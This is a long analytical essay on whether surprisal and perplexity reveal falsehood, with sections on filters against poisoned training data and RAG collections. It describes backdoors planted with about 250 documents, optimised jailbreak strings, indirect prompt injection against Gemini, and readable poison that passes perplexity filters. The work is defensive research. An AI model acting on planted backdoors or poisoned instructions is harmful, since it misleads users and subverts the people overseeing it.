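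Adding "not" reversed the result. According to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, the true statement that a robin is not a tree drew a larger N400 than the false statement that a robin is not a bird. The response depended on whether the two nouns belong together, and robins and trees are different kinds of thing with or without the "not".

Even without negation, the size of the N400 response is a doubtful measure of whether a sentence is false. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an experiment with sentences about Dutch trains, which are yellow. Readers had a larger N400 when a sentence called the trains white than when it called them yellow. The N400 was largest when a sentence called them sour, even though someone trying to mislead a visitor would call them white.

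In 2008, the psychologists Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg qualified the finding about negation. Hardly anyone would say that a robin is not a tree, because nobody supposes that it is. As *Contrary to Expectations* explains, they compared pointless denials of this kind with denials of something a listener might believe. Many people think scuba-diving is dangerous, so it makes sense to deny it, but there is little point in denying that bulletproof vests are dangerous. False words drew a larger N400 than true ones in the sensible denials, as they do in sentences without "not", but true and false words drew similar responses in the pointless denials. Readers can therefore take account of "not" at once if somebody might have a reason to say the sentence.

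A language model's surprisal can be low even when a sentence plainly contradicts the one before it. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the sentence "John is not in the kitchen", followed by "John is in the kitchen". The second "kitchen" should have been very surprising, but it had the third-lowest surprisal in the test sentence. "Kitchen" also scored low after "John is in the bedroom", although the same model identified that contradiction when asked directly. They suggest that the model assigns higher probability to words that are frequent in its training data or have already appeared in the context.

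### Where false claims are more surprising

The clearest evidence in favour of raw surprisal comes from pairs of nearly identical sentences. Kauf and colleagues tested three language models, each in two versions, on nearly 800 sets of sentences that people had rated for plausibility. The models gave "The actor won the award" a higher probability than "The actor won the battle", and the plausible sentence got the higher probability in 91% to 93% of such pairs. The figure was 93% to 97% for impossible reversals, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but only 71% to 82% for reversals that were merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Asking the models which sentence was more plausible usually gave worse results, though one model did better that way on the unlikely reversals.

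The models received no evidence in this test, so raw surprisal accounts for the result. But comparing paired sentences cancels out most of the effects of wording, and a filter that receives one message has no matching sentence to compare it with. The test also measures plausibility, not truth. Some actors have won battles, and a report that a particular boy tutored his nanny may be true.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, come closer to what a filter would have to do. They collected claims about COVID-19 and used GPT-2, a model from before the pandemic. They reasoned that a model exposed to reliable material should assign a higher probability to "information" than to "COVID-19" as the continuation of "5G communication transmits". The model gave "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002, which correspond to surprisals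 of 0.5 and 12.3 bits.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on evidence about the claims before measuring their perplexity, a step that the paper's title leaves out. To find the evidence, a program searched scientific articles, or source material gathered by journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and picked the three most relevant sentences for each claim. The researchers counted a claim as false if its perplexity was above a threshold. The method therefore measures surprisal given evidence. It also relies on a judgement about sources, because the program excluded quotations from social-media posts and anything said by the person who had made the claim.

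In the paper's printed examples, every false claim has a higher perplexity than every true one. The claim that respiratory droplets are the main route of infection scores 5.8, and the claim that people can catch the virus from overseas parcels scores 556.2. The separation was much weaker over the full sets. The system was right about 75.4% of 142 scientific claims, but 101 of them were false, so calling everything false would have scored 71.1%. On 340 claims from PolitiFact, it scored 74.4%, while calling everything false would have scored 77.4%. Still, rival systems trained on thousands of labelled claims did worse on the scientific set, and a system that always answers "false" can't help anyone find the true claims.

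The system rejected a true claim about the owners of a testing company because its style was odd and sarcastic. It could also make mistakes when the evidence refuted a false claim by repeating it with a negation. For the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19, the most relevant sentence said there was no evidence for this, but that sentence made the false claim easier to predict.

Another of the printed examples, the statement that there is currently no vaccine, has a perplexity of only 8.4. The statement was true in early 2020 and false by the end of that year, but the same model with the same evidence would still give it 8.4.

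A follow-up, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* by Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), shows how much the method depends on the evidence. This time the researchers put the evidence before the claim, did no further training, and used up to 50 labelled examples to set the threshold. They then repeated the test without the evidence. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model with 50 examples.

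| Claims | With evidence | Without evidence | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 science | 78.2% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| COVID-19 claims from PolitiFact | 72.8% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| Altered Wikipedia sentences (FEVER) | 73.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

In the first row, raw perplexity did far better than always answering "false". It is hard to say why, since GPT-2's training data contained nothing about COVID-19. Perhaps GPT-2 gives a low probability to bleach curing anything, whatever the disease, or perhaps health authorities write more predictable prose than people who spread rumours. The FEVER claims are a better test of content, because people made both the true and the false ones by altering Wikipedia sentences, so their style varies less. On those claims, raw perplexity did little better than chance.

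Lee and colleagues also added a negated copy of every claim in the scientific set, with the opposite label, so half of the claims were now true. The accuracy of a smaller GPT-2 model with two labelled examples and access to the evidence fell from 66.8% to 53.0%.

Shi and colleagues used newer models to test whether a sentence is more surprising when it contradicts the one before it. They put each pair into the frame "Since …, therefore …" and averaged the surprisal of the content words in the second sentence. With a single threshold for each of four models, this average separated contradictions from other pairs with 83% to 100% accuracy on simple facts from the database Wikidata. On ordinary sentence pairs written by people, accuracy was only 61.5% to 64.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

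The second result makes high surprisal only weak evidence of a contradiction. The best model's accuracy was 64.3%. If its errors are equally common in both directions, high surprisal is 1.8 times as likely when a message is contradictory as when it isn't. If one message in ten is contradictory, a high score therefore raises the probability of a contradiction from one in ten to about one in six. On pairs in which contradictions had their natural frequency of about 31%, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for never reporting a contradiction.

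Raw surprisal also tracked falsehood well on the facts about capital cities. With no preceding sentence, the model's surprisal was 18.1 for "Brasília" as the capital of Malta and 0.16 for "Valletta". This is the most favorable case for the second premise, because the fact is well known, the phrasing is standard, and nobody makes that error.

But the true sentence became the surprising one when the preceding sentence falsely gave the capital as Brasília. The score for "Valletta" rose to 2.5, and to 12.8 in the "Since …, therefore …" frame. Surprisal given evidence measures disagreement with that evidence, so it is a guide to falsehood only if the evidence is right.

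The best-known study of surprise and false news measured novelty rather than surprisal. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. For a sample of users, they compared the topics of each story with the topics of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from those earlier tweets than true stories did, and replies to them expressed more surprise.

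This supports the second premise for novelty, at least among stories that fact-checkers thought worth examining. It is weak evidence about surprisal, because a novel story can have low surprisal. False stories also spread faster and further than true ones, and the researchers suggest that novelty was part of the reason. Surprise evidently did not stop users from sharing them.

### Surprising truths and familiar errors

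In science, both retracted papers and highly acclaimed ones have higher average perplexity than ordinary articles. Zhang and Evans computed the perplexity of more than two million abstracts from papers published after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised them. With Llama-3-8B, ordinary research articles averaged 9.15, while 327 articles that journals later retracted averaged 12.09, which fits the second premise. But the papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25, and those behind the year's top breakthroughs in physics averaged 11.02. A perplexity cutoff low enough to reject the average retracted paper would also reject the average paper from *Nature*'s list.

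Retractions are also rare, at about one in 5,000 of these articles. If a journal distrusted the tenth of papers with the highest perplexity, and all 327 retracted articles fell into that tenth, only about one in 500 of the distrusted papers would be a retracted one.

High-perplexity papers appeared unusually often in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Reviewers at computer-science conferences disagreed more about these papers and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often in their reviews. The pattern reverses in the arts and humanities, where high-perplexity papers were less likely to reach top journals and received fewer citations.

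To test whether style could explain this, Zhang and Evans replaced more and more words in the abstracts with synonyms. The perplexity settled within half a standard deviation of where it had started. This suggests that content affects perplexity more than phrasing does over a whole abstract, where the effects of single word choices can average out. The result is weaker evidence about one-sentence messages, which have fewer words to average over.

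Conversely, familiar errors can have low surprisal. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and they have written this often enough for a model to predict it. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test called *TruthfulQA* (2021) from 817 questions that invite this kind of mistake. They call a false answer that is likely given the training text an "imitative falsehood". The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. They suggest that larger models are better at predicting what people write, including the misconceptions. Developers have since trained chat models extensively to answer well, and these models make such mistakes much less often. But a model trained only to predict text will still give a popular error a low surprisal.

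People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements repeated in every session rose from session to session, whether the statements were true or false. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Deliberately trusting text because of its low surprisal would be the same mistake.

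Repetition within a single prompt does not always sway models so easily. Kawada and Kellis, whose formula for a rational receiver appeared in the previous section, showed models the same message twice and found that the repeat had little further effect. A different second message had a larger effect.

### Errors that a model already favours

Kawada and Kellis's main experiments examine what happens when a model receives a false answer that it was already likely to give. Their opening example is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a calculator returns 137, the last digit is right, and a quick check won't catch the error. If the model was already likely to make the same mistake, the calculator's result will seem to confirm the wrong answer.

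They ran more than ten million trials with twelve open models, on eight kinds of problem. In the arithmetic tests, which covered nine of the models, they first measured the probability each model assigned to various answers when none had been suggested. They also had each model solve every problem 48 times and used half of the attempts to find its most frequent wrong answer. Then they presented either this typical error or a matched wrong answer, which was about as far from the truth, had the same relation to the correct last digit, and had not appeared in the model's own attempts.

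All nine models accepted their own typical errors more often than matched errors. Gemma-4-31B showed the largest difference, accepting its typical errors in 65.4% of trials and matched errors in 6.4%. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their typical errors 99% of the time, but they also accepted about two-thirds of the matched ones. One of the smallest models accepted nearly everything, so its two rates could differ only slightly.

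Depending on the model, these typical errors had a lower surprisal than the right answer on 77% to 96% of the problems in this comparison, and in the median case the wrong answer was between 18 and 15,000 times as probable as the right one. A filter that relied on these models' surprisal would therefore pass the false answer and stop the correct one on most of those problems. The errors it passed would also be the ones the model is most likely to adopt.

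This may seem to conflict with the finding that the models gave their priors too little weight. To measure that weight, Kawada and Kellis put a factor *w* into the odds form of Bayes' rule:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + shift

The shift is the message's push towards the answer it suggests, and the weight *w* is 1 for a receiver who follows the rule. The nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

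Giving the model's earlier preference a weight below 1 shrinks a favoured answer's advantage, but only a weight of zero removes it. Suppose a model's typical error starts 4 bits ahead of the truth, a matched error starts 6 bits behind, and a message adds 3 bits in favour of whichever error it states. With a weight of 1, the receiver ends up 7 bits in favour of the typical error and 3 bits against the matched one. With a weight of 0.4, it ends up in favour of both, by 4.6 bits for the typical error and 0.6 bits for the matched one, so the typical error is still more persuasive.

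A low weight therefore makes a model more open to foreign errors, though it remains most open to its own. The actual pushes for the suggested answer were roughly 10 to 52 bits, far larger than 3 bits. The formula is also incomplete, because in models that did not already accept almost everything, typical errors were more persuasive than their measured probability could explain.

Models also adopted wrong answers more readily from a tool than from a user, and they gave their own prior less weight when the suggestion came from a tool. In one small Gemma model, that weight fell to zero. A user could gain some of the same influence by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", even though nothing in the prompt proved that there was a calculator.

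A wrong suggestion sometimes helped. A near miss raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that the models could almost never solve, presumably because it pointed them close to the right answer. But a near miss cut the rate from 76% to 22% on problems that the models could usually solve without it.

The models often adopted wrong suggestions even when they could recognise the errors. One set of problems was logic puzzles in which a solution has to satisfy every condition on a list. Checking a solution only requires going through the list, even when finding one is hard. When Kawada and Kellis asked the models to judge solutions and allowed some working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. In a separate trial, they presented the same solutions as suggestions and asked the models to solve the puzzles. The models adopted between 93% and 100%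 of the suggestions that they had judged invalid. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution in the first task and adopted all of them in the second.

A model that calls everything invalid would also do well at rejecting invalid solutions, so these figures alone don't show that the models can tell valid solutions from invalid ones. When the researchers asked about single conditions and included satisfied ones, eleven models scored between 67% and 100% and the weakest scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models could therefore tell satisfied conditions from unsatisfied ones to some degree, and some did so perfectly.

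The models did the judging and the solving in separate prompts, so none was overruling a verdict it had just written. They seem to have hardly checked the suggestions they were given. On the scientific problems, ten of the twelve models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for working. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, 45% when it worked briefly, and 21% when it worked longest.

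## Perplexity filters against poisoned data

An attacker who plants poisoned data can word it to have low perplexity, which people who spread pandemic rumours or repeat old misconceptions don't try to do. Poisoned data is therefore the hardest test of the premise that false or deceptive text differs from what is normal in honest text. Security researchers have often tested perplexity filters against it because the filters take little compute and need no examples of past attacks. The filters are very good at catching poison that looks like gibberish, but they mostly miss poison that reads like ordinary prose.

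### Two places to plant text

Attackers can poison a model's training data or the documents that a RAG system searches. Much training data comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Attackers often want to create a backdoor, which makes the model do something harmful when a prompt contains a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the phrase.

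Poisoning a RAG collection changes what the model reads without changing the model. Most RAG systems find documents with a retriever, a smaller model that turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents that match the question best. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, point out that an attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted document and the document then changes the answer. Some attacks use an optimising program to search for tokens that improve the match with the question, and the strings it finds are usually unreadable.

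### Score, threshold, discard

A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute the perplexity of each document, then discards every document that scores above a threshold that an engineer chooses. Researchers often use GPT-2, an older model, for the scoring because it is small and free.

The threshold usually comes from the collection itself. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw 1,000 texts at random and set each limit so that 2.5% of them lie beyond it. This doesn't require knowing what the poison looks like, but it controls only how many ordinary texts the filter discards. How much poison the filter catches depends on whether the poison scores high, which the attacker can partly control.

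*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used perplexity to protect text classifiers from backdoors. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that inserting a meaningless word into a sentence raises its perplexity a great deal, so ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the change. In "The film was cf surprisingly moving", deleting "cf" makes the rest much easier to predict, which marks "cf" as a likely trigger.

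Interest in perplexity filters grew in 2023, after researchers found that certain optimised strings could make chat models comply with harmful requests. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found that such prompts had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2. Filtering on perplexity alone flagged too many ordinary prompts, so they trained a classifier that also used prompt length. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues scored both whole prompts and shorter windows within them. Both methods caught every optimised prompt they tested but could also reject harmless ones, which may leave users without an answer.

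Google has since tried the filter on emails containing hidden instructions for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that used unintelligible strings but poorly against one that used readable text.

### Readable poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same split in RAG collections. They used 2.7 million documents from Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, and 57,638 from FiQA, a financial one. For each of 512 questions, they picked three irrelevant documents at random and added poison to make a retriever return them. They repeated this for four retrievers, using two attacks with optimised token strings and two with readable text. The table shows the perplexities, computed with GPT-2.

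| Collection | Clean documents | Optimised token strings | Readable poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 143 | 113 to 12,021 | 74 to 119 |
| FiQA | 143 | 86 to 1,095 | 53 to 100 |

The optimised strings raised perplexity above the clean level in 13 of 16 cases, once to 84 times that level. In the other three cases, even the documents with these strings had lower perplexity than the clean ones.

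The readable poison always scored lower in perplexity than the clean documents, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also discard the typical clean document. Fluent poison generally passes perplexity filters because they mostly measure fluency.

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that instead measure how a document's match with the question depends on its parts. One of them, RAGPart, cuts each document into fragments, and the retriever turns each fragment into a list of numbers. RAGPart averages these lists over every possible combination of, say, three fragments and runs a separate search with each combination. It keeps the documents that appear in the most searches.

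Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned. Of the ten ways to choose three fragments, nine include at least one poisoned fragment. If one were enough to win a search, the attacker would win nine searches out of ten. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment too much for that, so a combination must contain both. Only three of the ten do, so the attacker loses the vote. The calculation depends entirely on this assumption, but RAGPart did reduce the success of all four attacks in their experiments.

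RAGMask hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and measures how much worse the document then matches the question. If hiding certain tokens makes the match much worse, they are probably there to attract the retriever, so RAGMask removes them and ranks the document again. RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches than RAGPart, but it needs more computation because the retriever has to run again for each group of tokens it hides.

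Both defences detect tampering, but a false document may show no signs of it. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a planted document that answers a question about the capital of France with "The capital of France is Berlin". Like a true answer, it matches the question because it is about the capital of France. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such a document, since retrievers encode a text's topic, not its effect on the answer.

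Surprisal might do better with this sentence, as it did with the capital cities in Shi and colleagues' tests. But one wrong name hardly changes a whole document's score, and most lies an attacker would want to plant are less obvious than this one.

### Scoring the halves separately

Averaging perplexity over a whole document can also hide a stretch of gibberish. Cheng and colleagues tested a whole-text filter on five collections against four kinds of attack, and it missed between 24% and 59% of the poisoned texts. With no attack under way, it flagged 14% to 22% of clean texts.

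Their own system, RAGuard, relies on the observation that poisoned texts are often uneven. It splits each retrieved text in two and calculates the average surprisal of each half, though they call this score perplexity. RAGuard flags a text if the difference between the halves is extreme in either direction, or if the higher score is unusually high.

Suppose one half of a planted text averages 10 bits per token and the other half 4. The whole text averages 7 bits, as does a clean but awkward text that averages 7 throughout. A filter that scores only the whole text can't distinguish them, but the difference between the halves is 6 bits in the planted text and zero in the clean one. The test on the higher of the two halves' scores is for texts in which both halves are bad, because the difference between them might be small.

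RAGuard also measures how closely each text matches the question and flags any that match suspiciously well. It fetches 15 texts instead of the usual 5, so that enough clean ones should remain after filtering. This works less well when attackers plant more than seven texts per question, because most questions have five or fewer relevant clean texts in the collection.

The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG, generally the hardest of the four attacks for a whole-text filter to detect. Each cell gives the share of poisoned texts the filter missed, followed by the share of clean texts it flagged.

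| Collection | Whole-text perplexity | Perplexity of halves | Halves and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.7%, 69.7% | 10.7%, 4.3% | 3.8%, 2.8% |
| MS-MARCO | 41.6%, 39.6% | 35.0%, 2.5% | 7.6%, 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | 58.7%, 70.4% | 29.5%, 4.6% | 5.9%, 9.9% |

On HotpotQA, the whole-text filter flagged 41% of the poisoned texts and 70% of the clean ones. A high score was therefore evidence that a text was clean, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The same was true to a lesser extent on Natural Questions. False alarms were much more common during this attack than with no attack, and it is unclear why, since the clean texts come from the same collection.

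Some of RAGuard's false-alarm figures are hard to believe. The system discards a text if any of its three tests is positive, so all three together must discard at least as many clean texts as any two. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that the difference and similarity tests flagged 40% to 46% of clean texts without the third test, while all three together flagged 3% to 10%. The similarity rule is also puzzling. As described, it flags any text that matches the question better than 97.5% of a random sample, but nearly everything a retriever picks out of millions of texts will match that well.

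The advantage of scoring halves is harder to dismiss because it reduced the share of missed poison in all three collections, with or without the similarity test. RAGuard also caught at least 92% of poison reworded to resemble clean text. But that result is for the full system, which includes a similarity test that doesn't depend on fluency, so it doesn't show that perplexity can catch fluent poison.

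### Falsehood and gibberish in training data

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues poisoned training data with medical falsehoods. They used AI to generate 150,000 articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

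The poisoned models performed about as well as the unpoisoned ones on five medical benchmarks, TechSpot reports, so standard tests did not reveal the damage. Neither better prompts nor further training on instructions solved the problem. A perplexity filter would probably have let the articles through too, because text written by one language model is usually easy for another to predict.

Alber and colleagues had more success when they checked the models' output against established medical knowledge. They used a knowledge graph, a database of terms and the relations between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their program picks out the medical phrases in a model's output and looks for them in the graph. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful output (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and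 precision (the share of flags that are correct), was 85.7%. Together these figures imply a precision of about 80%.

This check compares a claim with other evidence, so good writing does little to help a falsehood pass. But the check is only as reliable as the graph, and a true finding that nobody has added to the graph yet might fail.

Gibberish is much easier for a perplexity filter to catch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical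 amount for a large model.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The same 250 documents worked even though the largest model trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

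The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so each poisoned document contained several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict random tokens, so their surprisal averages at least log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits per token. The clean documents in Pathmanathan and colleagues' test averaged about 7 bits per token. A filter should therefore catch nearly all of the 250 poisoned documents with a threshold that few ordinary documents would reach. This is an inference from how Souly and colleagues built the documents, because their experiment studied the amount of poison and did not test detection.

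Backdoors do not require gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could easily measure its effect during training. They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and another, in a later stage of training, that made models comply with harmful requests. These poisoned examples used ordinary language, and success again depended mainly on their number rather than their percentage of the training data.

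GPT-2 might flag the German text, but it would probably flag unpoisoned German too. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, compares GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a model trained on more varied data. GPT-2 gave weaker and less stable estimates for languages other than English, and using it raised the false-alarm rate by about six percentage points.

### Unusual inputs without an attacker

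Probability can be a poor guide to what is unusual even when nobody is trying to get past a filter. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained image models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models then assigned pictures of house numbers a higher probability than new pictures from CIFAR-10, whereas a good anomaly detector would assign them a lower one. In one model, the average surprisal was 2.39 bits per colour value for the house numbers and 3.46 for the new CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers found the same effect in three types of model, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 pictures a higher probability than house numbers.

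*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes such results to a bias towards simple inputs. A picture with large areas of similar colour is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever the model has seen before. Similarly, a page of short sentences in common words will have low perplexity whether or not it was written to deceive.

The most probable input may also be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprisal of about 74 bits, compared with about 97 bits for a sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that they were wrong about the coin, but a filter for high surprisal would rate that sequence as the least suspicious of all.

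*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's probability is close to what is usual for the training data, and flags it if it is too high or too low. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. For text, it might flag some of the readable poison in Pathmanathan and colleagues' collections, which scored well below the clean documents. But it would also flag honest text that is plainly written.

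*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect model would not be enough to solve these problems. The result applies to continuous data, for which a model gives each point a probability density instead of a probability. Density measures how concentrated probability is around the point, so it depends on how we choose to describe the data.

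Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre, all lengths being equally likely. If we describe each square by its side, every square has the same density. If we describe it by its area, the large squares have the lowest density, and if we describe it by 1 divided by its side, the small squares have the lowest density. All three descriptions contain the same information, but a detector that flags low density would give a different result for each. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give the data points almost any densities we like.

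The proof does not directly apply to text, because a language model gives each string an actual probability. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a similar problem remains, since the probabilities depend on arbitrary choices such as how to split text into tokens and which language to write in.

A detector can remove the dependence on how the data is described by dividing a point's density under the distribution of normal data by its density under a second distribution that represents anomalies. But someone then has to specify what anomalies look like. Likewise, someone judging the reports of Laplace's witnesses has to know what they tend to say when they are wrong.

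### What a flag is worth

Poison is rare in most collections, so even a fairly accurate filter will mostly flag clean documents. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean documents. In a collection of a million documents:

- 100 are poisoned, and the filter flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the filter flags 49,995 of them.

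Of the 50,085 flagged documents, 90 (about 0.18%) are poisoned. Someone who checked them in random order would read over 500 documents on average for each poisoned one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

The numbers are worse for training data. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had around 155 million clean documents, if those were about as long as the poisoned ones. The same filter would flag 225 poisoned documents and almost 8 million clean ones.

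A perplexity filter's flags are much more likely to be correct in a test of a RAG defence, because the researchers plant several poisoned documents for every question. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned texts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If a system retrieves 15 texts and 5 are poisoned, the filter will flag an average of 4.5 poisoned texts and 0.5 clean ones, so 90% of its flags will be correct. If nobody has attacked a user's question, every flag is a false alarm. A filter can therefore be accurate in a published test even if nearly all its flags are wrong in daily use.

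How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with flagged documents. If it discards them, the filter in the example reduces the poison from one document in 10,000 to about one in 95,000, but also removes 5% of the clean documents. That may be a good trade-off for web training data, where one page can often replace another, but it is a bad one for a hospital's records or a company's contracts. The clean documents lost may also be mainly unusual ones, such as those in minority languages.

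A perplexity filter is still useful as a first layer of defense because it at least stops attackers from using unreadable strings. It takes little computation and, according to the Gemini paper, may add none, because the model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway. Gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used scores so far above normal text that an engineer can set the threshold very high and keep false alarms rare. Scoring parts of a document separately can then find gibberish within an otherwise normal page.

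Other defenses have to catch poisoned text that reads naturally. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved content came from and comparing outputs with biomedical knowledge bases. These checks should apply to documents that pass the perplexity filter as well as to those that fail it. If an attacker uses ordinary wording, poisoned text passes the filter about as often as clean text does, so passing is no evidence that a document is clean.

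## The reliability of the source

A planted page about a drug can read as well as an honest one, and the clearest difference between them may be who published them. A source's reliability is the probability that what it reports is true, and it varies with the subject and over time. A harbour master may be right about today's arrivals 99 times in 100 but no better than anyone else at predicting next year's wheat price. A language model is also a source, and a chatbot with old training data was right about who governed Venezuela until the morning of the raid.

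The best evidence of reliability is usually a track record, the share of a source's past reports that turned out to be true. If seven of eight earlier reports were correct, and the receiver had no opinion beforehand, a standard estimate adds one success and one failure to the count and gives 8/10, or 80%. A source also needs access to the facts. A witness with a perfect record cannot say who left a building if she was at home at the time. Reputation is what other people believe about a source's record and access. It is often the only evidence a stranger has, but it can be out of date, since a newspaper may keep its good name for years after dismissing its reporters.

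Establishing a source's track record requires comparing its reports with outcomes. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a new pregnancy test, whose makers can try it on many women and wait to see who was pregnant. But a court may hear a witness only once, about an event that will never recur. In such cases, a receiver can assume that strangers are moderately reliable, say 66%, or judge the source by how plausible its claim is, which again makes surprise evidence about the source.

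### Judging a source by its claims

Suppose a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 99% of the time, or a guesser, who flips a coin. The source asserts a yes-or-no claim that the receiver had given a prior probability of 0.01.

- An expert would assert it if it were true and she got it right (0.01 × 0.99), or if it were false and she got it wrong (0.99 × 0.01). The total is 0.0198.
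- A guesser would assert it with probability 0.5.

The probability that the source is an expert falls from 0.5 to 0.0198 ÷ (0.0198 + 0.5), or about 0.04. If the claim's prior were 0.9 instead, an expert would assert it with probability 0.892, and the probability that the source is one would rise to about 0.64.

The receiver should also raise her belief in the improbable claim slightly, from 1% to 2.9%. If she later learns that the claim was true, she should raise the probability that the source is an expert to 0.66, even though the claim's implausibility had counted against the source's expertise.

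The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model much like this in 2003. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, explain that a reliable source in this model always reports the truth, while an unreliable one's reports have no connection with it. Let *h* be the prior of the claim and *a* the probability that an unreliable source would assert it anyway. A reliable source asserts the claim exactly when it is true, which has probability *h*, so

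odds that the source is reliable, after = odds before × (h ÷ a)

If an unreliable source flips a coin, *a* is 1/2, and any claim with a probability below 1/2 will lower trust in its source. But *a* can be much smaller. When a source names the winner of a million-ticket lottery, *h* is one in a million, and a guesser would also pick that ticket one time in a million. The report has high surprisal, but it should leave trust in the source unchanged. A claim counts against its source only if an unreliable source would have been more likely than a reliable one to make it.

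Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows for more kinds of source. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, define reliability on a proposition as the chance that the source asserts it, given that it is true and the source says anything about it. For simplicity, they assume that the source is equally good at reporting that the proposition is false. The receiver spreads her belief over every possible reliability from 0 to 1, where 0 is a source that always says the opposite of the truth. If *P* is her prior for the claim and *t* is the average of her beliefs about reliability, then

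belief after = tP ÷ [tP + (1 − t)(1 − P)]

The receiver also revises her trust in the source. She multiplies the probability of each possible reliability *x* by *xP* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *P*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. When *P* is below 1/2, this favours low values of *x*. Vallinder and Olsson show that her trust therefore falls after any message she thought less likely than not, and rises after any she thought more likely than not, however much she trusted the source before.

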